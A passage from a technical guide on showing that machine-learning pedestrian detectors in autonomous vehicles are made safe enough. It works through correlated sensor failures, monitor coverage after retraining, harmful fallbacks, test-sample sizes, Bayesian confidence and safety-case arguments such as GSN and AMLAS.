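Lidar found 49% of all pedestrians but only 36% of those the camera missed. One reason is distance, because people farther away look smaller in the image and return fewer laser points. Both detectors missed 82% of the pedestrians who were far away and returned few laser points. Even within 10 metres, both detectors missed the same object nearly twice as often as they would if their errors were independent, so distance explains only part of the overlap.

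We can infer little about the shuttle from the miss rates, because they count every labelled object in single video frames and concern lidar rather than radar. Comparing them with the rates expected if the sensors' misses were independent is more informative, because it shows that two physically different sensors can still miss many of the same people.

Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that proving two channels nearly independent takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. The p² calculation is roughly right only if the correlation between the channels is no larger than p. The statistical error in a measured correlation is about 1/√N after N tests, so a maker needs at least about 1/p² tests to show this. Directly demonstrating a failure rate of p² for the whole system takes about the same number. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) also describes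 the independence of redundant machine-learning components as difficult to demonstrate.

Measuring how often the mitigations fail together makes more sense. The shuttle's maker can run each simulated encounter four times: with neither mitigation, with the monitor alone, with the radar check alone and with both. These runs provide the values for every cell of the first table in this section, without any assumption about independence.

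### How a better model can weaken its monitor

Those measurements hold only for the version of the detector that the maker tested. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) investigated how a model's continued learning affects its safety monitor. They used a simulated car driven by a single neural network, the controller, which turned sensor data directly into steering and braking. A separate monitor used lidar and software without machine learning to detect obstacles, and braked hard if a collision seemed imminent.

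The researchers saved five versions of the controller during its training and tested each on 2,400 trips, covering 150 routes at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each combination. The car first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the trips with the monitor, letting it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. The monitor's coverage was the share of crashes it prevented. The table compares crashes per kilometre for the two safest versions, the second and the fifth.

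| Traffic | Version 2 alone | Version 5 alone | Coverage, version 2 | Coverage, version 5 | Version 2 with monitor | Version 5 with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

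Version 5 was safer than version 2 in all four kinds of traffic without the monitor, but more dangerous in all four with it, though only slightly so in normal traffic. In traffic with twice the vehicles, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 without the monitor but 18% more often with it. An engineer who assumed that the monitor's coverage had stayed the same would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre for version 5, but the measured average was 0.174.

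Terrosi and colleagues explain that the controller had learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to help, so the monitor could prevent a smaller share of the remaining crashes. This accounts for the fall in coverage but not for the rise in crashes. Suppose retraining halves the shuttle detector's misses from 1,000 to 500, removing only misses that the monitor already caught. The monitor now catches 400 of the remaining 500, so its coverage falls from 90% to 80%, but the number of injuries stays at 100.

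For the total to rise, version 5 must also cause more crashes of the kind that the monitor cannot prevent. It may have learned new unsafe behaviour or, because each trip ended at the first crash, it may have driven further and reached more difficult stretches of road. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The simulation is weak evidence about how often this happens. Even the best version of the controller crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres on its own in normal traffic, and all five versions came from a single course of training. Coverage also did not always fall, since it stayed at 76% between the first and second versions while the controller's own crash rate in normal traffic fell from 0.95 to 0.50 per kilometre. Terrosi and colleagues present their results as proof that the effect can occur and do not claim that it is common. A safety case therefore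 cannot assume without evidence that the effect is absent.

The shuttle's maker therefore has to repeat the four-way test after each retraining, before it releases the new detector, and should not reuse the old 90% or 60%. Terrosi and colleagues describe this as much more onerous than assessing the model and the monitor separately. Rerunning the same simulated encounters reduces the work. The maker should also choose between versions of the detector by comparing the injuries that remain with all mitigations running. A version that misses 700 pedestrians may be better than one that misses 500, if the monitor and the radar check deal with more of those 700.

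Developers could also train the detector on the encounters in which every mitigation failed, since those matter most, but they would then need new encounters for the test. Training the detector to avoid setting off the monitor is riskier. The detector might learn to avoid only the errors that the monitor recognises, which would reduce coverage further. Terrosi and colleagues leave this question to future research.

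### False alarms that hurt people

Needless braking can injure passengers and also lead to collisions from behind, which Terrosi and colleagues note are frequent for some autonomous test vehicles.

The crash figures leave out the harm from unnecessary braking, since the monitor could brake only when a crash was about to happen. It raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of the time steps in which it had no reason to intervene. At ten steps a second, that is one false alarm every 10 to 25 seconds on average. Many would have come in quick succession, so there would have been fewer separate stops. Even so, a real vehicle that braked hard at each of them would be dangerous to follow. The monitor made every version of the controller safer in the simulation, but it might not have done so on a road.

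Retraining can change this harm too. A controller might learn a bold manoeuvre that it could complete safely, but the monitor brakes partway through. The maker therefore has to measure false alarms again whenever it measures coverage.

If any one of several channels can brake the vehicle, adding more channels usually adds more false alarms. A common remedy is to brake only when two or more channels agree, but the vehicle then misses more people. In Gottschalk and colleagues' test with five views of a digit, at least one network was right 97% of the time and at least two were right 92%. If these were pedestrian detectors, requiring two to agree would raise the share of missed people from 3% to 8%.

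### Fallback actions that are dangerous themselves

An alarm helps only if the system has something safer to do. Ferreira and colleagues found that complex systems that rely on cameras often respond by handing control back to a human driver or braking hard. A handover can be hazardous when the driver has to react quickly, and an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway. A simpler controller would be a better fallback in principle, but it is hard to design one that can navigate without the failed perception system.

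When a drone flies over a city, its fallback can do more harm than the error it guards against. Guerin and colleagues studied a drone that must make an emergency landing after losing track of its position. A neural network labels the ground in a reduced-resolution image and proposes circular landing areas that seem free of roads and buildings. A monitor then checks each area at full resolution and rejects any that seems to contain either. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, which may be over a busy road.

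The researchers tested the monitor on 420 images, most of them with added fog, blur or other damage, and scored it in two ways. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195 when judged by the landing areas it accepted or rejected. When judged by where the drone landed, the gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard 0.212, so the monitor removed only about a third of the hazard. Only the second score counts wrong rejections, which matter because rejecting a good landing area can leave the drone with nowhere safe to go. In some cases the gain was negative, so the drone would have been safer without the monitor.

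A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how a fallback can injure someone on the road. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for Cruise and General Motors, and the engineering firm Exponent did the technical analysis. In a report published in January 2024, the firms found that the car had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. Its software was designed to pull over after a side collision instead of staying where it was. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars in November 2023.

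Pulling over is a sensible precaution after many minor collisions, since a car that stays in its lane can cause another crash. It was dangerous here because the car's software had not correctly located the pedestrian. The fallback relied on the software's model of the car's surroundings when that model was wrong, so the original error and the failure of the fallback had a common cause.

An assessor should therefore treat each fallback as a function with its own hazards, and check what information it needs and whether the failure that triggers it could also corrupt that information. The shuttle's fallbacks are simple. The monitor slows it, and the radar check stops it. Stopping is usually safe at low speed on a town street, but much less safe on a tram crossing. Moving off again is safe only if the shuttle can tell that nobody is underneath or directly in front.

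### The shuttle's combined total

In a million encounters, the radar check also makes 5,000 false stops. Suppose one in 1,000 of them injures someone, which adds 5 injuries.

| Injuries per million encounters | If the mitigations were independent | As measured |
|---|---|---|
| Left by the monitor | 100 | 100 |
| Prevented by the radar check | 95 | 60 |
| Left by both | 5 | 40 |
| Caused by false stops | 5 | 5 |
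| Total | 10 | 45 |

The shuttle's risk is 4.5 times its limit of 10, although it would just meet the limit under the independence assumption. Tested alone, the radar check prevents 950 injuries, but once the monitor is in place it prevents only 60 more. Subtracting the 5 injuries it causes leaves a residual benefit of 55.

The total combines injuries to pedestrians with injuries from false stops, which mostly affect passengers and people in vehicles behind. The limit of 10 came from the rate at which human drivers injure pedestrians, so a stricter analysis would set a separate limit for passengers and people in vehicles behind. The shuttle would still fail, because the 40 injured pedestrians alone are four times the limit.

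The maker could make the radar check more sensitive. If false stops cause one injury per 1,000, this reduces total injuries only if it adds fewer than 1,000 false stops for each extra injury it prevents. To bring total injuries down to 10 without adding false stops, the radar check would have to prevent 95 of the 100 injuries that the monitor leaves, which is the figure that the independence assumption wrongly gave.

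The total also assumes that the monitor's false alarms hurt nobody. They cause about 10,000 needless slowdowns per million encounters, not counting those on empty roads. A slowdown is gentler than an emergency stop, but if one in 1,000 injured someone, the 10 added injuries would cancel out the 10 that the monitor prevents beyond those the radar check would prevent alone. The maker therefore has to measure the harm from slowdowns before it can claim that the monitor makes the finished shuttle safer. It also has to find out what the 40 encounters in which both mitigations fail have in common, because a third mitigation will help only if it works in those.

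## How much test evidence it takes

Suppose the shuttle's maker improves the radar check until simulations show fewer than 10 injuries per million encounters. How much the assessor can trust that result depends on how many encounters the maker tested and how it chose them. All shuttle figures are again illustrative.

### Testing the whole shuttle

In the simplest test, the maker runs a fixed number of encounters, and the shuttle passes only if it injures nobody. If the true chance of an injury is p per encounter, the chance of n encounters without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The maker chooses n so that a shuttle exactly at the limit would pass by luck no more than 5% of the time, which gives 95% confidence:

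(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a limit of 10 per million, n is about 300,000. The shuttle meets a pedestrian about once every 33 kilometres, so this test would take 10 million kilometres on the road. A fleet that runs 50,000 hours a year at 20 kilometres an hour would need ten years.

ISO 21448 contains an equivalent formula for test distance but does not prescribe a confidence level. Its example uses 67%, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. The shuttle would need about 111,000 encounters at 67% confidence and about 460,000 at 99%.

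A confidence of 95% means that an inadequate shuttle would pass at most 5% of the time, not that the shuttle has a 95% chance of meeting its limit. Many adequate shuttles would also fail. One that injured 5 people per million encounters, half the limit, would fail nearly four times in five.

The maker can allow one injury if it raises the number of encounters to about 474,000, but it must decide this before the test. Extending a failed test, or repeating it, gives an inadequate shuttle another chance to pass by luck. With three attempts at the original test, a shuttle exactly at the limit would have a 14% chance of passing at least once.

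### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats trials as independent, which video frames are not. If the camera takes 50 images of each pedestrian, 300,000 images cover only 6,000 encounters. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) uses a model in which each result depends on the one before. If x is the overall failure rate and λ is the chance that a failure follows a failure, the chance that a failure follows a success must be:

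x(1 − λ) ÷ (1 − x)

When λ equals x, the trials are independent. When λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and new runs begin only a tenth as often as independent failures would. A failure-free test then needs ten times as many images, or about 3 million to support a limit of 10 failures per million. The maker seldom knows λ, so it should count each encounter, rather than each image, as one trial.

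Encounters can also depend on one another, for instance if many take place on the same clear morning. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, expected dependence to matter little when failures are absent or rare, but called for more research. However, Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated the lowest confidence that could be justified by an assessor who has some doubt that the encounters are independent. As failure-free results accumulated, this confidence first rose and then fell towards zero, because an unreliable system can also produce a long run of successes if conditions stay easy. Although this is a worst case, it is a good reason to spread testing over many days, places and kinds of weather.

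The encounters must also reflect real use. Even a representative test contains few examples of rare conditions. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a wheelchair user, the test includes about 300 such encounters. If the shuttle injures no wheelchair users in them, the maker can claim with 95% confidence only that it injures fewer than 1 in 100. That bound is a thousand times the limit for pedestrians overall, so a separate limit for wheelchair users would need its own test.

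The result applies only to the version tested. After retraining the detector, the maker has to restart the count from zero unless it can justify keeping some of the earlier evidence.

### Splitting the test

The maker could instead show that the mitigations stop 99% of the detector's misses. By the same formula, this takes 299 misses, all stopped by the mitigations, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. But the detector misses 1,000 people per million encounters, so collecting 299 misses takes about 299,000 encounters. This doesn't reduce the testing needed unless the maker can provoke misses, for example in a simulator or by altering images.

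If it can, it needs two results: how often the detector misses people in ordinary use, and what share of misses the mitigations stop. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* explains that the chances of error add up, so 95% confidence overall allows a 2.5% chance of error in each result. Suppose the detector misses 100 people in 100,000 ordinary encounters. At 97.5% confidence, its true miss rate could be as high as 1,216 per million. To reduce that to 10 per million, the mitigations must stop 1 − (10 ÷ 1,216) = 99.2% of misses. To show that they do, the maker must provoke 447 misses, and the mitigations must stop every one.

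The split test requires 100,000 ordinary encounters and 447 provoked misses instead of 300,000 encounters. The ordinary encounters can come from recorded video, because they test only the detector. If the recordings come from an older vehicle, the maker must also show that they lead to the same kinds of error as video from the new vehicle. The split test does not count injuries from needless braking, so the maker has to measure those separately.

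### Whether provoked misses resemble real ones

Provoked misses are useful only if the monitor and the radar check respond to them as they would to real ones. The maker could easily provoke misses by blurring images of people standing in the open, where radar gets a clear echo. But many real misses might involve children half hidden by parked cars, where the echo is weak. The blurred images would then produce hundreds of misses that the radar check catches, and would hide how often both mitigations fail on the same miss.

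Researchers often check a simulation by comparing a model's results on matching real and simulated scenes. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) did this with scenes inside a car, and the results agreed for 89% of the features compared. The paper recommends such simulation for early validation, but 11% disagreement is far too much to support a claim that a mitigation stops 99% of misses.

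Simulation may be more reliable for choosing between designs than for measuring their error rates. *FailBench* (2026) tested models that judge whether a robot has completed its task. The models ranked almost identically on real and simulated cases, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but the simulated cases were about 1.3 points easier. The shuttle's maker could use a simulator like this to pick the better of two monitors, but it could not ignore an error of that size when the mitigations are allowed to let only 1% of misses through.

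Even when a model's results on real and synthetic images agree, it may have relied on different parts of each image. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) compared 96 real street images with synthetic versions from ten image generators. For each of three driving models, they searched for a small change to the image that shifted the output by a set amount, and recorded where the change fell. In 426 of 2,880 comparisons, the synthetic image ranked well on appearance and output but poorly on whether the changes fell in the same places. A steering model might follow lane edges in the real image but something in the sky in the synthetic one. In *C-DFF*, Safaei (2026) also concluded from 2,126 image pairs that matching outputs do not establish that a model used the same evidence.

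The researchers ranked the images only against each other, so the 426 cases, about 15%, are not a failure rate. They also did not test whether the mismatched images led to wrong conclusions about safety. In many cases a simpler check would have revealed a problem. With the basic generator, the areas one model marked as drivable in the real and synthetic images overlapped by only 38% on average.

Simulated weather needs its own validation. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that testers should compare simulated rain with real rain, rather than rely on the equipment's intensity setting, and check that the model's performance declines in the same way in both. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) ran 10,782 simulated scenarios and calibrated the simulation with a limited set of real-vehicle tests. The real tests confirmed that perception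 got worse as expected, but there were too few of them to confirm a failure rate.

The shuttle's maker has 100 real misses from its recordings. It can test whether the monitor and the radar check would have reacted to them in time, and whether the provoked misses include the same kinds of people and conditions. But even if the mitigations catch all 100, this shows only that they catch at least 97% of real misses. Raising that figure to the claimed 99.2% depends on the simulation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including simulation, and found none that could fully replace road testing.

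### Reused data and wrong labels

The calculations also assume that engineers have not used the test data to improve the system. If they adjust the monitor's alarm threshold after seeing which of the 299 misses escape, they may fit it to those particular misses. Trying many settings causes a similar problem. Suppose each of 20 settings stops exactly 99% of misses, and so has a 5% chance of passing. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 64%. The true chance is lower because the settings share test data, but it is probably still above 5%.

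The safest remedy is a test set that the engineers never see. The maker can also plan for 20 attempts by dividing the permitted 5% by 20, which raises the number of misses needed from 299 to 597.

Label errors can hide the most dangerous cases, because people who label images may overlook some of the same pedestrians as the detector. Suppose the detector misses 1,000 pedestrians per million encounters, and the labellers overlook 50 of those 1,000. The maker then measures 950 misses per million encounters and never tests the mitigations on the other 50. If the mitigations prevent injury in 99% of the labelled misses but only half of the unlabelled ones, about 35 people are injured instead of 10. A second team could relabel a sample with the help of radar or lidar to estimate how many people the first team overlooked.

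Alarms are harder to label because once the monitor has slowed the shuttle, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad suggest reconstructing this from recorded data, but the answer depends on the simulation. They do not include uncertain labels in their calculations.

### Weighting results by how often inputs occur

A maker can get more from limited test data if it knows how often different inputs occur. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended a reliability assessment model, first proposed by Zhao and others, that uses this information. It divides all possible inputs to a classifier into small cells and calculates:

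failure rate = sum over all cells of (chance that the next input falls in the cell) × (chance that the classifier gets an input in the cell wrong)

Developers estimate the first chance from data collected in use and the second by testing random small variations of an input. The cells must be small enough that every input in a cell has the same correct label.

One demonstration used points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. The plain average error rate over the cells was 0.30%. Weighting each cell by how common its inputs were raised the rate to 0.49%, because errors were concentrated near the border between two classes, where inputs were common. Images have far too many cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers, estimate how common such images are, and test a random sample of cells.

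The result depends heavily on how the developers label cells that contain no collected data. They let the classifier label these cells itself, by majority vote. If a detector consistently missed children in a certain kind of fog, the majority label would be "nobody there", and the misses would count as correct. This might help explain why the classifier in the demonstration got 1.8% of ordinary test points wrong, over three times the estimate.

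The published upper limit of 0.4899% also looks too low. The formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, but the published limit matches the result of adding 1.96 times the variance. If the published variance is correct, the limit should be about 0.88%, which is still well below 1.8%.

The weights can also be wrong. Developers often collect similar numbers of each kind of image so that the model learns them all, and the resulting dataset does not show how common each kind is on the road.

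If the maker has reliable weights to correct the result, it could also test in fog more often than fog occurs, a method called importance sampling. Engineers would first have to describe how often each combination of road, weather and traffic occurs. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* found no published road test that used this method to justify a shorter test distance.

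### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 300,000-encounter figure does not account for evidence of good engineering. With Bayesian inference, an assessor can include such evidence in a prior, which is a judgment of how likely each failure rate is before the test, and then update it with the test results. But a complete prior usually contains assumptions that nobody can justify. For example, the widely used Jeffreys prior would cut the shuttle's test to about 192,000 encounters, only because it gives more weight to failure rates near zero.

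Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief and then uses the least favourable prior that fits it. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists it among the most common methods for estimating the failure rates of automated vehicles. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues start from a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. After n trials without failure, the lowest justified confidence that the rate is no higher than the limit p is:

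θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In this worst case, a system that meets the goal only just meets it, and one that misses the goal has a failure rate just above the limit, where it is most likely to complete the test without failing.

For the shuttle, p is 10 per million. Suppose the engineering goal is 1 per million.

| Confidence before the test that the shuttle meets the goal | Failure-free encounters needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
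|---|---|
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 10% | 571,000 |

If the assessor's prior confidence is below about 56%, this method requires more testing than the ordinary calculation. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for a claim that automated cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The ordinary calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. With 90% prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, the requirement falls to 69 million miles, but with 10% it rises to 476 million.

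The saving therefore depends on the prior confidence, which must come from evidence outside the test. That evidence could be verification of simple safety functions that do not use machine learning, or the record of similar systems. The shuttle's maker would struggle to justify a prior confidence of 90%, since its simulations showed 45 injuries per million encounters before the latest improvements.

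A single injury would also greatly increase the amount of testing needed. To allow for one, the assessor has to state the lowest realistically possible failure rate. If this is one per billion encounters, an injury raises the requirement from 83,000 encounters to about a million, roughly twice as many as in the ordinary test that allows one injury.

The type of failure can matter as well. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor that can raise false alarms or miss errors. Under one set of beliefs, a single failure of known type reduced the justified confidence to zero, and no further successes could restore it. This happened because the beliefs allowed for the possibility that a good monitor almost never fails in that way. An assessor who knew only that some failure had occurred would have been more optimistic, calculating that confidence could recover. An assessor can avoid the permanent loss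 of confidence by justifying a minimum rate for each type of failure.

The method can also carry evidence over from an old version to a new one. If the old version has completed the 69 million miles and the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, the new version needs about 19 million miles. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. For the shuttle, a better score for the retrained detector would not be enough to justify 99% confidence, because a better detector can make its monitor less effective.

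*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) applies the same worst-case approach to the chance that a system will operate without failure for some future period. This may be more useful to an assessor approving a time-limited trial.

### Error estimates during operation

The shuttle can also adapt its driving to how much test evidence it has for the current conditions. Developers sort images not used for training into groups, for example by visibility and light, and calculate an upper limit on the detector's error rate in each group. If the detector makes no errors on 3,000 independent daylight images, the limit at 95% confidence is 0.1%. If it makes none on 60 independent dense-fog images, the limit is about 5%. During operation, the shuttle identifies which group the current conditions fit and drives more slowly if that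 group's limit is high.

A related method, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible answers, such as "pedestrian or lamp post", instead of a single answer. Developers use separate data to determine how inclusive the sets must be to contain the right answer in, say, 95% of cases. If the set for an object in the road includes "pedestrian", the shuttle can slow down.

Both methods assume that the inputs on the road resemble those used to calculate the limits. A new camera, an unusual winter, or a visibility sensor that puts a foggy image in the daylight group can break this assumption. The guarantees also hold only on average. If a tenth of the images are foggy, a conformal predictor can reach 95% overall by being right on 99% of clear images and only 59% of foggy ones. Separate guarantees for each condition avoid this problem but need enough data for each. Neither method necessarily helps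 when the detector misses a pedestrian entirely.

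## Writing the argument that the mitigation is sufficient

The shuttle's maker now has simulation results, provoked misses and 100 real misses from its recordings. The assessor still needs to see how this evidence supports the claim that a mitigation is good enough. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to argue that their measures are effective, and developers in many industries set out such arguments in goal structuring notation (GSN), a standard way of diagramming them.

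In GSN, a goal is a claim. The author divides each goal into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. A strategy explains the reasoning behind a division, and a solution is an item of evidence. Other symbols show the context in which a claim applies, the assumptions behind it and the justification for a strategy. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that the argument holds only while its stated context does. An author can also mark a goal as undeveloped to show the assessor that it still lacks support.

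### Six claims about the radar check

Suppose the limit is 10 injuries per million encounters and the monitor leaves 100. The improved radar check prevents 97 of those, but the check's false stops still cause 5, so the total is 8. The top claim is that the radar check and the other mitigations together keep the shuttle within its limit. This claim divides into six smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Usual gap |
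|---|---|---|
| The error matters: missed pedestrians cause injuries that the other mitigations do not prevent | Simulated encounters with the monitor on and the radar check off, which leave 100 injuries | Developers pick an error because it is easy to detect and never show that it causes harm |
| The radar check acts on this error | Tests on the misses that get past the monitor, in which radar picks up the person and the shuttle stops in time | The tests use easier errors, or count alarms that come too late |
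| The measured effect is real | The same encounters with and without the radar check, using data the engineers have not seen | Engineers tuned the check on the test data, or report only the best of several variants |
| The effect carries over to the road | The 100 real misses, and a comparison of real and simulated radar echoes | The simulated images look realistic, but nobody has compared the failures |
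| The radar check adds no greater harm | A count of false stops over whole journeys and of the injuries they cause | The count leaves out empty roads, or nobody has tested the stop itself |
| The remaining risk is within the limit | Total injuries with all mitigations running, with a statistical margin | The maker multiplies separate failure rates, or gives a best estimate without a margin |

Strong evidence for one claim cannot make up for weak evidence for another. The radar check may prevent 97% of the remaining injuries in a simulator, but if the simulated radar echoes are too clear, that result may not hold on the road.

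The last claim can fail even when the estimated total is below the acceptable limit of 10 injuries per million encounters. If the maker counted 8 injuries in one million simulated encounters, the true rate could be as high as 14 per million at 95% confidence. At the same injury rate, the maker would need about 7 million encounters to bring that upper bound down to 10. A simulator can run that many, but the case then depends even more on the claim that simulated results carry over to real use. Some safety cases must also argue that no further reduction in risk is practicable, which meeting the limit does not show.

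The author should also explain why these six claims are enough. In a related notation, claims-argument-evidence, this explanation is a "side claim". Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use the notation in safety-case templates for autonomous systems, written for Britain's defence laboratory. One side claim might be that the radar check can affect injuries only by stopping the shuttle. That would be false if the radar software shared a processor with the detector and slowed it down, since the detector might then find people later.

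### How AMLAS divides the argument

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the safety case of a whole machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

- defining the scope of the safety case
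- deriving requirements for the model
- preparing the data
- training the model
- verifying it
- deploying it in the system

Each stage has a ready-made argument in GSN with blanks for project details. The top claim is that the component satisfies the safety requirements the system's designers allocated to it.

This structure covers more than the six claims do. At the data stage, developers check whether the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, so they could find a shortage of wheelchair users before anyone has proposed a mitigation for it. But the structure shows less about what each mitigation contributes. An AMLAS argument could show that the shuttle's detector meets its requirement in fog without showing whether the extra fog images made any difference. Paterson and colleagues ask developers who combine training techniques in a new way to show that the techniques still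 work as well as expected, but they do not ask for a comparison with and without each technique.

Mitigations outside the model enter an AMLAS argument at two points. When designers allocate the requirements, they may set a weaker requirement for the model if a component without machine learning provides a backup. AMLAS assumes that this allocation is correct, so the safety case for the whole system has to justify it. Shahbeigi and colleagues relaxed their lane detector's accuracy requirement in this way, without a figure for what the other mitigations achieved. The shuttle's maker would therefore put the six claims in the system's safety case and use them to support the allocation.

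For deployment, the 2021 guidance includes one claim that the system monitors for the errors its developers predicted and another that it responds to them acceptably. In one of its examples, a pedestrian detector is required to be 80% accurate, and the car compensates for errors in single images by taking the majority result from a series. This works only if the errors differ from image to image. The 2025 version's argument diagram for deployment covers hardware changes, integration tests and assurance after release. Its accompanying text discusses monitoring and recovery, but the diagram has no separate claims about detecting errors and responding to them. An author who uses the 2025 diagram should add the two claims from 2021.

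Research teams have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert, emergency braking for pedestrians and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Paterson and colleagues regard this as some evidence that the method is usable, but are still evaluating how well it produces a clear safety case. They list how to define precise metrics for safety requirements as an open question.

### A proof that exposed a missing claim

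Arguments in GSN use ordinary language, so it can be hard to see when one claim does not follow from another. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) translates one such argument into formal logic and uses a computer to check whether its conclusion follows.

Their example is a detector that draws a box around each pedestrian in an image. Developers usually score a box by its overlap with the correct one:

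overlap score = area shared by both boxes ÷ total area covered by the two boxes together

A predicted box with a higher intersection-over-union score can be less safe. Suppose a pedestrian's correct box is 50 pixels wide and 100 high. A predicted box that has the right height but leaves out a fifth of the width scores 4,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.8. A second box, 100 pixels wide and 110 high, contains the whole person but scores only 5,000 ÷ 11,000 = 0.45. A vehicle that treats everything outside the box as free road and keeps no extra distance could hit the pedestrian if it used the first box, but would avoid them if it used the second. Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe only if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box.

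No detector of the time came close to drawing perfect boxes. The best one scored a mean average precision of 78.5% on COCO, a standard collection of test images. Cheng and colleagues added a post-processor, a small program that enlarges every box, rather than retraining the detector. To set it, they measured how much each predicted box in the training images would have to grow to cover its label. In their example, one box had to be 1.9 times as wide, another had to be 1.8 times as wide and 1.2 times as high, and a third was already large enough. The post-processor uses the largest value in each direction, so here it makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high. Enlarging boxes has no effect when the detector draws no box for a pedestrian.

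Two claims at first seemed enough to show that the post-processor works:

- **Training data:** the training images are a faithful approximation of the ODD.
- **Coverage:** in every training image, the enlarged box covers the pedestrian's label.

The goal was for the enlarged box to cover the pedestrian in every image from the ODD. When Cheng and colleagues wrote these statements in the language of PVS, a program for checking proofs, the goal did not follow, because the coverage claim is about labels rather than the pedestrians themselves. If someone drew a label that left out a pedestrian's legs, the enlarged box could cover the label but not the legs.

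The proof needed a claim that every label in the training images contains the whole pedestrian. It also needed a rule so obvious that nobody had written it down: if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. With both additions, the proof runs as follows for every training image d:

enlarged box(d) covers label(d), and label(d) covers pedestrian(d)

therefore enlarged box(d) covers pedestrian(d)

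The training-data claim then extends this result from the training images to the whole ODD.

Supporting the missing claim requires evidence that the developers might not otherwise have collected. AMLAS has a similar rule in its data stage. In the stop-sign example, each label must contain the entire sign, even if something hides part of it, and the evidence is that the labellers were trained and that someone checked a random sample of labels. Even if the checker finds no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen labels, up to 1% of all labels could still be wrong, at 95% confidence.

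The training-data claim is a much bigger problem. It states that anything true of the detector's behaviour on all training images is also true on all images in the ODD. A detector that found every pedestrian in training would then never miss one on the road, which assumes away the main difficulty with machine learning. Cheng and colleagues call their version of the claim "extremely strong" and say they chose it to keep the example simple. The formal version is even stronger, because it applies to any definable property of an image, including being in the training set. All training images have that property, so the claim, taken literally, can be true only if the training set contains every image in the ODD.

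The coverage claim has the opposite weakness. It is true almost by definition, because the developers chose the enlargement to fit those same images. They could replace both claims with a test on new images. If the enlarged boxes covered the label in all of 3,000 independent images from the ODD, the developers could claim with 95% confidence that the boxes miss the label in at most 0.1% of cases. After allowing for the 1% of labels that could be wrong, they could claim with 90% confidence overall that the boxes cover the pedestrian in at least 98.9% of cases. This conclusion is weaker than "always", but the developers could support it with evidence.

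Even a perfect proof of the goal would leave some of the six claims open. Larger boxes can make a person on the pavement seem to be in the road, so the vehicle may brake for no reason. An example requirement in the 2021 AMLAS guidance allows a box to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that contains the pedestrian. The post-processor would break that rule whenever the detector had drawn the box correctly. The proof does not show how many such errors would occur or how many people the vehicle would still injure.

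### Confidence scores

Some researchers propose giving each piece of evidence a numerical score and using the scores to calculate how confident an assessor should be in the top claim. Suppose an assessor fully trusted both original claims in the box-enlarging argument and scored each 100%. Cheng and colleagues point out that a common method, Dempster's rule, could then give the goal 100% as well, even though the goal doesn't follow without the claim about labels. They conclude that such a result is only an upper limit on confidence. The calculation includes only the claims in the diagram, so it leaves out any that the author forgot.

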